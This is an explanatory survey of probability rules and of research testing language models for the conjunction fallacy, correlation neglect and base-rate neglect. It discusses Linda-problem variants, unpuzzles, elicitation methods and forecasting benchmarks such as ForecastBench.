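# Correlation neglect and conjunction errors in language model probabilistic reasoning

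## The rules of probability and the errors that break them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a text. Because it can answer questions in ordinary language, people ask it for forecasts and advice, and they often want a probability, such as the chance that a bill passes, that a patient has a disease, or that a rumour is true. A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the probabilities that anyone gives to related claims have to be consistent with one another. People often get this wrong. They rate a detailed story as more likely than one part of it (the conjunction fallacy), treat related events or reports as unrelated (correlation neglect), and give too little weight to how common a thing is (base-rate neglect). Researchers now test language models for the same errors, and the tests rely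 on a few rules of probability.

### Two related events

Let A be the event that dock workers strike at a certain port next month, and B the event that a certain shipment arrives late. Suppose that P(A), the probability of a strike, is 0.6 and that P(B) is 0.5. Suppose also that a strike makes a late arrival more likely, so that P(B|A), the conditional probability of B given A, is 0.75.

The joint probability, P(A and B), is the probability that both happen. The product rule gives it:

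P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

In 100 months like this one, 60 would have a strike, and the shipment would be late in three quarters of those, or 45. Since the shipment would be late in 50 months overall, 5 months would have a late shipment but no strike, 15 would have a strike but no late shipment, and 35 would have neither.

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 45 | 15 | 60 |
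| No strike | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The probability that at least one of the two happens is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.65. We subtract P(A and B) because the 45 months with both events would otherwise be counted twice, once among the strikes and once among the late shipments.

Two events are independent when learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. P(B|A) then equals P(B), and the product rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The strike and the shipment are not independent, so using this formula for them gives incorrect values of 0.30 for the joint probability and 0.80 for "A or B".

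Without P(B|A), the two single probabilities still limit the joint probability. It can be at most the smaller of the two, here 0.5, because every month with both a strike and a late shipment is a month with a late shipment. It must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. In the example the lower limit is 0.1, because 60 strike months and 50 late months out of 100 must overlap in at least 10. So 0.6 and 0.5 alone allow any joint probability from 0.10 to 0.50, and 0.30 is only one of the possible values.

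The law of total probability splits an event according to whether another one happens:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Here 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.4 × P(B|not A), so P(B|not A) is 0.125. If someone accepted the first three numbers but put the chance of lateness without a strike at 0.4, P(B) would have to be 0.61, which contradicts the 0.5 they had already accepted. Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, and these could not.

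### Learning from evidence

The probability of a strike given a late shipment differs from the probability of a late shipment given a strike. Of the 50 late months, 45 have a strike, so P(A|B) is 0.9, and P(B|A) is 0.75. The gap can be far wider, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows with American deaths in 2000. About 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people aged 75 or over died that year, so the probability of death given old age was 0.082. Deaths at all ages totaled 2.4 million, so the probability of old age given death was 0.57.

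Bayes' rule relates the probability of a strike given a late shipment to the probability of a late shipment given a strike. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds of a strike, before any news of the shipment, are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.125 = 6, because a late shipment is 6 times as likely with a strike as without one. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, or a posterior (the probability after taking the evidence into account) of 0.9, as in the table.

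Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

With natural logarithms that is 0.41 + 1.79 = 2.20. *Bayes' rule*, from Arbital, an online collection of mathematical explanations, recommends this form partly because it gives a better sense of the strength of a piece of evidence. Each new piece adds its own amount to the running total, but this works only if the pieces are independent of each other given whether the claim is true.

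### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or than B alone. This is an error whatever the facts, because a joint probability cannot exceed the probability of either event.

The best-known test comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a sketch of an invented woman. Linda is "31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright". She has a degree in philosophy, and at university she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined protests against nuclear power and weapons. They then asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

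- "Linda is a bank teller."
- "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

Of these students, 85% chose the second statement, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, meaning that people answer by how well Linda resembles the typical member of each group. Adding feminism to the description improves the resemblance but shrinks the group.

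The students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, and on that reading their choice can be sensible. In the shipping example, "late" has a probability of 0.50 and "late, with a strike" 0.45, but "late, without a strike" has only 0.05. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading by having another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where there is no reason to read one as excluding the other. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. Rewording the first statement as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" lowered the error rate to 57%, and asking people which statement they would bet on lowered it to 56%. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Wording and training therefore matter a good deal, and 85% is the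 rate for one question and one group of students.

Tversky and Kahneman reserved the term "conjunction fallacy" for cases where people directly compare a conjunction with one of its parts. When one group judges the conjunction and another judges its parts, they spoke of conjunction errors. The same distinction applies to language models, since a researcher can put both statements in one request or send them separately. Most tests put both in one request. For example, *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaces Linda with new characters such as Kai, a community leader who cares about preserving his cultural heritage, and asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations.

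### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating related events, or related pieces of evidence, as independent.

Correlation neglect with events means multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent, such as multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 and reporting a 0.30 chance of both a strike and a late shipment when the right answer is 0.45. If events tend to happen together, multiplying makes the chance of both too low and the chance of at least one too high. If they tend to exclude each other, the errors reverse. Two candidates for the same seat may each have a 0.4 chance of winning, but the chance that both win is 0, not 0.16. Errors grow quickly with the number of events. If ten suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all fail exactly when a shared factory does.

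Correlation neglect is harder to detect than the conjunction fallacy. The four numbers 0.6, 0.5, 0.30 and 0.80 are coherent, since they respect both limits and satisfy the formula for "A or B" exactly. The mistake shows only when we also know that P(B|A) is 0.75. A tester can therefore catch a conjunction fallacy without knowing anything about Linda, but a test for correlation neglect needs either events whose dependence is known or a model that gives a conditional probability inconsistent with its joint probability.

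When combining evidence, correlation neglect takes the form of double counting, which means crediting one source's information more than once. In the strike example without the shipment, the prior odds are 1.5. A local reporter writes that a strike is coming, and such a report is six times as likely if that is true as if it is false, so the posterior probability is 0.9. A second outlet then publishes the same story. If its reporter talked to different people and the two reporters' errors are independent, the second report multiplies the odds by six again, to 54 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If the second outlet simply copied the first, the odds should stay at 9 to 1. Someone who answers 0.98 in both cases is neglecting the correlation, adding 1.79 to the log-odds for a copied story that should add 0.

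Something similar happens with language models. In a study by Schuster and colleagues, reviewed in Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. The study measured which of two conflicting documents a model sided with, not how much a repeated report changes the probability a model assigns.

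### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is before one looks at the specific evidence, and base-rate neglect is giving it too little weight. Medical tests are the standard example. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, built test questions around a signal that appears in 90% of cases where a condition is present and 10% of cases where it is absent. If 1% of cases have the condition, a positive signal raises the probability to only 8.33%. At a base rate of 10%, the probability rises to 50%, and at 30% it rises to 79.41%. Someone who looked only at the 90% figure would answer 90% all three times, which is about eleven times too high when the base rate is 1%.

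Partial neglect can also be measured in log-odds form. The signal's contribution is the same in all three cases, so when the base rate changes, the log-odds of the answer should change by the same amount as the log-odds of the base rate. Correct answers plotted against the base rate in log-odds therefore lie on a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0 means that the base rate had no influence, and a slope between 0 and 1 means partial neglect. Jhang fits this slope to each model's answers and interprets it alongside the size of the errors, because a model can have the right slope and still give answers that are consistently too high or too low.

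### Getting a probability out of a language model

These checks require probabilities. Obtaining them is called elicitation, and there are four common ways to do it with a language model.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. In work that Jhang reviews in *Hearsay or Fact?*, models' stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100% and was mostly a multiple of 5. If a model's stated confidence is already 100%, it cannot rise when supporting evidence arrives. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, all 15 model set-ups gave fewer answers at the extreme ends of the scale.

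A researcher can instead ask the model to choose between options, as in the Linda problem. The choice shows which option the model ranks as more probable, but not how probable it considers each one. Some systems attach a probability to each option, but that figure is the chance that the option is the right answer, not the chance that Linda is a bank teller. It also depends on the order of the options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model named Jev on a conjunction problem. Jev assigned the correct option an average probability of 93.6% when it came first and 86.5% when it came second, though its choice never changed.

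Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. The count can differ greatly from the model's own estimate. A model that thinks a strike is about 60% likely may answer "yes" every time, which gives a count of 100%. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, named only 2 different destinations in 300 separate choices for departures from one airport, but 35 when asked once for the whole distribution. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that even for a coin or a die, models can describe the probabilities correctly and still produce heavily biased flips and rolls.

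Finally, one can read a model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities come directly from the model, but they measure how likely a wording is in a given context. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

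Conditional probabilities are harder to elicit because asking how probable "if A, then B" is does not quite ask for P(B|A). Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, therefore split the sentence in two. For example, they asked models to suppose that Mark is wearing socks, then asked how probable it is that his TV will be working. When models rated the whole "if" sentence instead, their ratings followed P(B|A) but in most cases also depended on whether A was a reason for B.

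The results of coherence tests can also depend on whether the related questions go into one request. Jhang's multi-estimate study tests both, asking for the probabilities of A, B, "B and A" and "B or A" in four separate requests or all together. Answers vary randomly between requests, so a model that puts "late" at about 0.50 and "late, with a strike" at about 0.45 will sometimes give the second a higher probability by chance. A single request removes that noise, but it also puts the statements side by side, where the model can use the rule to make its answers consistent.

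How much the methods disagree depends on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently worded questions, including direct requests for a probability and offers of bets, about each of 500 cases in three fields. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' answers shifted with the framing, and these models often required a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide within a single model. Given the probabilities and asked only for the best decision, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose reliably when it could reason first, but without reasoning its choices matched the probabilities in only 87% to 90% of cases.

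## The Linda problem and other tests of the conjunction fallacy in language models

The Linda problem worked on Tversky and Kahneman's students because it was new to them. Language models, however, learn from the kinds of textbooks, popular psychology and web pages in which the question and its solution have circulated for over forty years. A model may answer "bank teller" because it applied the rule that a joint probability cannot exceed the probability of either event, or because it reproduced a solution from its training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have changed the question, and the error rate depends a great deal on what they change.

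### New characters and meaningless labels

Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, replaced Linda with Mary, a 22-year-old student of natural sciences who is a vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. They asked whether Mary is more likely to be a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause. In April 2024 they put the Linda and Mary questions to the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini. They asked each chatbot each question 68 times, in a new conversation each time and with the options shuffled. ChatGPT chose the single event in 98.5% of its answers about Linda but only 42.6% of its answers about Mary, and Gemini did so in 92.6% and 58.8%. The chatbots often mentioned the original experiment when they answered about Linda, so they probably recognised it.

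Gemini's drop is less serious than it looks, because it clearly preferred the conjunction in only about 9% of its answers about Mary. Another 32.4% were inconclusive, a category that includes replies calling the two options equally probable. Such replies are poor estimates but not conjunction fallacies, because P(A and B) can equal P(A).

Even on the Linda problem, mentioning the rule did not guarantee a consistent answer. In one reply, Gemini called the feminist bank teller more probable, linked to an encyclopedia article on the conjunction fallacy, and then explained that this option was statistically less likely. Peruchini and Teixeira also wrote a longer version of each problem with eight statements to rank, including the conjunction, its two parts, and fillers such as "Mary plays piano for a hobby". The fillers make it harder to notice that one statement contains another.

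Results also depend on how much the problem is changed. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) reported no conjunction choices in 100 trials with close variants of the Linda problem, but a rate of 73% with a version built around a person's occupation and interests.

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, removed the meaning from a conjunction question by replacing its suggestive words with arbitrary labels, a method they call hashing. The original question, which Suri and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5, describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. In the hashed version, the options become "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". A second hashed version adds neutral descriptions, such as "a property describing their hair" for "long hair".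 They ran the original question 20 times and each hashed version 10 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (through Microsoft's Copilot), Gemini and Llama 2 70B. The models made significantly fewer conjunction errors on the hashed questions.

Recall cannot explain that improvement, since a sentence about b321 and 4l5i resembles nothing a model would have memorised. But the experiment uses only one question, and its two options are almost equally probable. The woman is already reading, so she very likely enjoys it. If 20% of such women are artists and 95% of those artists like to read, the probability that she is an artist is 0.20 and the probability that she is an artist who likes to read is 0.19. A model that picks the wrong option has therefore made a very small error in its estimate.

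### Testing for token bias

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model's success depends on surface wording. In their definition, a model has token bias if changing some words in a problem, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction. They generated hundreds of new problems, altered one feature in each, and gave both versions to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

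The statistics use only the pairs in which a model gets one form right and the other wrong. Call the number of pairs solved only in the original form b, and the number solved only in the altered form c. If the change makes no difference, the model's slips should fall on either side equally often, so b and c should be close. The test statistic is

z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

Suppose that a model solves 20 pairs only in the original form and 60 only in the altered form. Then z is 40/√80, or about 4.5, and chance alone rarely takes it beyond 2 in either direction. (The numbers are invented.)

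Jiang and colleagues also varied how well the extra detail fit the story. In the problem about Kai, the community leader who cares about his cultural heritage, they replaced "participates in cultural preservation organizations" with "learns to play the ukulele". Across 400 such pairs, nearly all the models did significantly better when the extra detail was unrelated to the description. Fame also increased errors. One question about a singer's 2027 tour asked whether it was more likely that her first show would flop, or that it would flop but she would eventually sell over a million tickets. Models made more errors when the singer was Taylor Swift than when she was "Lauren".

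Another test kept the question the same and changed the solved example before it. All the models did better over 500 questions when the example was the Linda problem than when it told the same story about someone named Bob, although the name has no bearing on the logic. Hints also helped, whether they named the fallacy or spelled out the reasoning. The significance tests show that these differences are not due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are, and with several hundred pairs even a modest difference can be significant.

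### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old, and later ones do much better on the classic questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten well-known questions about beliefs correctly, and its successor Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and no longer found the errors reported in earlier studies. These improvements could come from better reasoning or, because the questions are all published, from better recall.

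*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) offers better evidence, using 50 conjunction items of its own. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and Mistral Large) violated the conjunction rule between 0% and 10% of the time. In 27% to 47% of cases, the same models broke another rule, that a probability should move steadily in one direction as the evidence for or against a claim grows stronger. A model that respects the conjunction rule can therefore still give inconsistent probabilities.

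Jev, the decision model discussed earlier, is an exception. Models of this type answer a fixed question with a probability instead of text (Li, He and Li, 2026, *Beyond Calibration*). *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* compares Jev's answers to the original conjunction problem and an adapted version. Both ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and the adapted version incorrectly in all 500. On the adapted version, it gave the correct option a probability of 2% to 3%, and its reported confidence averaged about 95%.

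The result on one adapted question could be a fluke, so the same researchers wrote 30 more, varying the subject, the wording, the language and the plausibility of the added event. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses, so its perfect score on the original problem did not predict its performance on these questions. It was wrong every time on nine of them and right every time on eleven, and on two others its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the options were swapped. Because Jev answered each question 500 times, the results measure its behaviour on these 30 questions very precisely, but they are a much weaker guide to its error rate on others.

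### A Linda question with an obvious answer

One way to show that a model is recalling a puzzle's solution is to change the puzzle so that the solution is wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by lightly editing 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. They called the edited versions "unpuzzles".

In the Linda unpuzzle the description is the familiar one, with a sentence added at the end: "She is active in the feminist movement." The options are now:

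- "Linda is a bank teller."
- "Linda is active in the feminist movement."

The second option repeats something the question has just stated, so its probability is 1. The first can have any probability up to 1, and nothing in the description suggests that it is high. The answer is the second option, and seeing this requires no knowledge of probability.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, chose the first option. Its reply identified the question as a version of the Linda problem, listed the original's two options, and explained that P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). The rule is correct, but neither option in the new question is a conjunction. Even if the second option had been "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", it would have been exactly as probable as "bank teller" alone, because Linda's activism is certain.

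Across all 97 puzzles, o1 got 87% of the originals right but only 60% of the much easier unpuzzles. On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, it answered wrongly with reasoning almost identical to the original solution. To check that the models could handle the simple logic, Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same structure. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on those 64.

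| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better when the unpuzzle no longer resembled the original puzzle, and o3, which scored highest on the unpuzzles, did no worse on them than on the originals.

The way Malek and colleagues built the set exaggerates the gaps, though. They told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models did not. But they kept a version in a new setting only if the model that wrote it also answered it correctly. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The o1 reply about Linda is still good evidence of memorisation, since o1 states the old question and then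 answers that one.

### Dice, doors and sheep

Avena and colleagues tested eight models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, on a broader range of probability problems. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, four times per problem. Most questions asked for a number, so the models could not guess from a list. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 0.59 on 20 problems chosen or written because intuitive answers to them tend to be wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on those 20, at 0.84, and the models generally did better with reasoning.

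They then compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions. The models were nearly perfect on the famous versions, except for Simpson's paradox, but on average their performance fell by over 20% on the disguised ones. One disguised problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, randomly opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, and it is the ordinary one. The contestant now does better by keeping the original door.

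At the start, the chosen door is equally likely to hide any of the three prizes. How likely the host is to reveal the ordinary sheep depends on which one it is:

- If the chosen door hides the golden sheep, the host can only reveal the ordinary one, so the probability is 1.
- If it hides the car, the host picks between two sheep, so the probability is 1/2.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can only reveal the golden one, so the probability is 0.

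The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the chosen door hides the golden sheep rather than the car, a probability of 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is correct in the famous version.

The fall of over 20% is a rough figure. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem behind its disguise, which makes the effect of disguise look smaller than it is. A new story can also make a problem harder in itself, so Avena and colleagues left one disguised paradox out of the comparison.

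In a third experiment, the researchers added a wrong opinion to the question, beginning "My take". A wrong answer alone cut accuracy by 11% relative to the earlier results, and a wrong answer with a fallacious justification written by the researchers cut it by 7%. Using another model's wrong answer as the justification cut it by 34%, for example from 0.59 to about 0.39. Accuracy fell for every model, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

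Avena and colleagues' results show that a high score on textbook exercises is a bad guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar problem with a tempting wrong answer. Their conclusion that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners is stronger than their results support. They picked the 20 hard problems because intuition fails on them, and without a human score on the same problems, we can't tell whether a score of 0.59 is poor.

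### Stereotypes or familiar wording

Two explanations of these errors are common. One is that models learn stereotype reasoning from text by people who judge by resemblance, so they too favour the option that best fits the description. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces cognitive biases in models partly to such text and partly to training on the preferences of human raters, who have the same biases. The other is that models rely on familiar wording, so they answer correctly when a question resembles one whose solution they have seen and poorly when it does not.

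Most of the results fit both the explanation that models rely on familiar wording and the explanation that they reason by stereotype. For example, models do worse on the Mary version of the problem than on the Linda version. If they rely on familiar wording, this is because they don't recognize the Mary question. If they reason by stereotype, they make the same error people make on Mary, and avoid it on Linda only because they remember the solution.

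The Kai and hashing experiments separate reliance on stereotypes from reliance on familiar wording, and both support the stereotype explanation. Kai's problem is equally new to a model whether he preserves his culture or plays the ukulele, yet the models did worse when the detail fitted the description. The hashed café question is less familiar than the original, so models relying on familiar wording should have made more errors on it, but they made fewer.

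The Linda unpuzzle, by contrast, suggests memorisation rather than judgement by resemblance. Judging by resemblance would lead to the correct answer, "active in the feminist movement". The o1 model chose "bank teller", which fits neither the stereotype nor the facts, and only the memorised solution explains that choice. Stereotypes also don't easily explain the effect of changing "Linda" to "Bob" in a solved example, because the new question that the models had to answer stayed the same.

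Both explanations are partly right. A plausible account is that resemblance makes a model more likely to choose the conjunction, and that a familiar puzzle triggers a learned correction, sometimes where it does not apply. The low error rates on Cho and Koshiyama's new items suggest that strong recent models can often apply the conjunction rule itself.

Instructing a model to answer as a person would can also bring back the human error. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people in surveys. People gave "bank teller" an average rating of 2.43 and "feminist bank teller" 3.38, a gap of 0.95. Twins based on DeepSeek V4-Flash gave ratings of 2.46 and 4.72, a gap more than twice as large. Four of the six models tested exaggerated the human error, and the other two, both older DeepSeek models, understated it. Because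 twins are meant to answer as people would, these ratings are not the models' own best estimates, but they do show that current models can readily draw on the stereotype.

### What "probable" and "and" mean

All of these tests rely on a model taking "probable" and "and" in the sense of probability theory, but people often use these words differently in conversation. "Probable" can mean something closer to "plausible, given what you have told me", and a feminist bank teller makes the more plausible story. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that "and" can indicate an order in time, a cause, or a union of sets instead of their intersection, as when "invite friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group. Models learn from conversational text, so they may learn these readings as well. A model that picks the conjunction would then be answering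 sensibly under one of these readings.

Some of the test items are open to this objection. As with Linda, a listener could take "an artist" in the café question to mean an artist who does not like reading, and would then be right to pick the other option. One of the templates that Jiang and colleagues used has a similar problem. Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty, and the options are that she would buy food at the grocery store, or that she would buy food there *because* of some reason that a model fills in. The second option is formally a conjunction, but a reader might well see the two options as the same claim with and without an explanation. The benefit of hints also fits the objection. If naming the fallacy improves a model's answers, the model may have been able to apply the rule but failed to identify the question as one that called for it, although a hint that strong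 can also reveal the answer.

The objection does not explain some other results. Jev's original and adapted questions both add an activist group to an occupation, so a loose reading of "and" should have affected both equally, yet Jev was always right on one and always wrong on the other. The objection also doesn't apply to the Linda unpuzzle, where neither option contains a conjunction.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) directly tests two inferences about "probably" and "and". The first is the conjunction rule in words, which says that if "A and B" is probable, then A is probable and so is B. The reverse inference, from A and B each being probable to "A and B" being probable, is invalid. For example, two independent events with a probability of 0.6 each are both probable, but the chance that both happen is only 0.36. Neither inference involves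 a character sketch, so a model that gets them wrong has misused the words and was not misled by a stereotype.

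## Do models multiply the probabilities of related events?

Many forecasts involve events that share a cause. For example, a plan often needs several things to go right, and they tend to go right for the same reason. Multiplying their separate probabilities then makes success look less likely than it is.

### Five steps that share a condition

Suppose a company needs a permit from each of five offices of the same government. If the government supports the project, each office approves with probability 0.9. If it opposes the project, each office approves with probability 0.3. Support and opposition are equally likely, nobody outside the government knows its position, and the offices decide independently given that position.

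To an outsider, each permit has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.6⁵ = 0.08 for all five. The correct calculation multiplies within each world, where the decisions really are independent, and then averages the two results:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.295 + 0.001 = 0.30

Nearly all of this comes from the good world. With two permits the error is modest, but it grows quickly:

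| Permits needed | Multiplying 0.6 | Correct probability | Correct ÷ multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 28.8 |

If the company needs only one of the five permits, multiplying overstates its chance of success. It gives a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 for at least one approval, but the correct figure is 0.92. The chance of getting no permit is therefore about 8%, not 1%.

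Multiplication also gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The first approval raises the probability of a good world from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the second permit's probability from 0.6 to 0.75. If all earlier permits are approved, the third has a probability of 0.84, the fourth 0.88 and the fifth 0.89. The product 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.88 × 0.89 is 0.30, as before.

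### Forecasts broken into steps

Forecasters often split a hard question into easier ones. This invites correlation neglect, because they naturally ask how likely each step is on its own, when they need its probability given the earlier steps. For example, the probability that a third office approves might be 0.6 on its own but 0.84 given that the first two approved. If a forecaster asks a language model about each step in a separate request, the third request won't include the first two approvals.

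Dividing the process into more steps makes the underestimate worse. The company's real chances stay the same, but each extra step with a probability below 1 lowers the product. A chain of steps also describes only one route to the outcome. If the company can appeal against a refusal, its chance of getting all five permits is higher than its chance of five approvals in a row, even when that is calculated correctly.

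Some prompts elicit conditional probabilities but not enough information to calculate the overall probability. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people on a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In one of its prompts, written by experienced forecasters, the model names two or three statements that would change its forecast, gives new odds for the event if each were true, and then settles on overall odds. The prompt doesn't elicit the probability of each statement or the odds of the event if the statement were false, and the law of total probability needs both. For example, suppose an office approves a project with probability 0.9 if the government supports it and 0.3 if not, and the government supports it with probability 0.5. The overall probability of approval is 0.6, but the prompt would elicit only the 0.9.

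A similar problem affects arguments. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step of an argument does not amount to good evidence for the whole argument, partly because the steps may rest on the same data.

The opposite error comes from telling the five steps as a story. The minister comes to favor the project, the first office approves it, the others follow, and the outcome seems natural. Someone who judges the story by how well it fits together, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with Linda, may give all five approvals together a probability of 0.7. This is a conjunction fallacy because a single approval has a probability of only 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 avoids the fallacy but is still far too high.

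Correlation neglect and conjunction errors can push an estimate in opposite directions and cancel out. We can't tell from an answer of 0.30 alone whether a forecaster understood the shared condition or started from 0.08 and raised the estimate because the story sounded good.

Elections are a real example of a shared condition. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about American politics in 2025. The presidential election in between is a coin flip, and many of the questions depend on who wins. The paper warns that the best way to top a ranking may be to guess the winner and make every other forecast as if the guess were right.

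When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster who gambles on that event can beat honest forecasters. Forecasting studies usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to become president, and every question has a 90% chance of "yes" under the first and 10% under the second. An honest forecaster says 0.5 each time and always scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first candidate says 0.9 each time and scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is worse, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster. This would almost never happen over many independent questions, because the lucky and unlucky guesses would even out.

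### What a direct test would need

To test whether a model multiplies, a tester could describe two related permit applications and ask for the probability that each is approved and the probability that both are. A model that answers 0.6 for each and 0.36 for both has treated the approvals as independent. With the same 0.6 for each, an answer of 0.45 for both would not assume independence.

There appears to be no published test of whether models multiply the probabilities of related events in real forecasting questions. Betting-based coherence tests can't detect this error. If a model gives each of two events a probability of 0.6 and both together 0.36, its probabilities are coherent, so nobody can build a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses whatever happens) from them. The available evidence is about how well models forecast pairs of events, read joint probabilities from a table, and estimate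 how often things occur together in the real world.

### ForecastBench's combination questions

The original version of ForecastBench comes closest to testing whether models multiply the probabilities of related events. Every two weeks, Karger and colleagues released 1,000 questions. Half were single questions, such as whether inflation will be above 3% next month. The other half were "combination questions", each of which paired two single questions from the same source. For each pair, the model had to give the probability that both events happen, that only the first does, that only the second does, and that neither does.

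Some single questions came from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The rest, called dataset questions, came from public statistics. Each asked about eight dates from a week to ten years ahead, so a pair of them needed 32 probabilities, four for each date. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report in their conference slides that each model made about 11,250 forecasts per round, 9,000 of them for pairs.

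The paired questions were meant to make forecasters think about dependence. Karger and colleagues explain that the American stock market reaching a record high and Spain winning the next World Cup are probably independent, while a record high and an American recession are not. One actual pair in the set was about whether each of two French weather stations would be warmer on a later date than on the day the forecasts were due. A cold spell over France on the later date would affect both stations.

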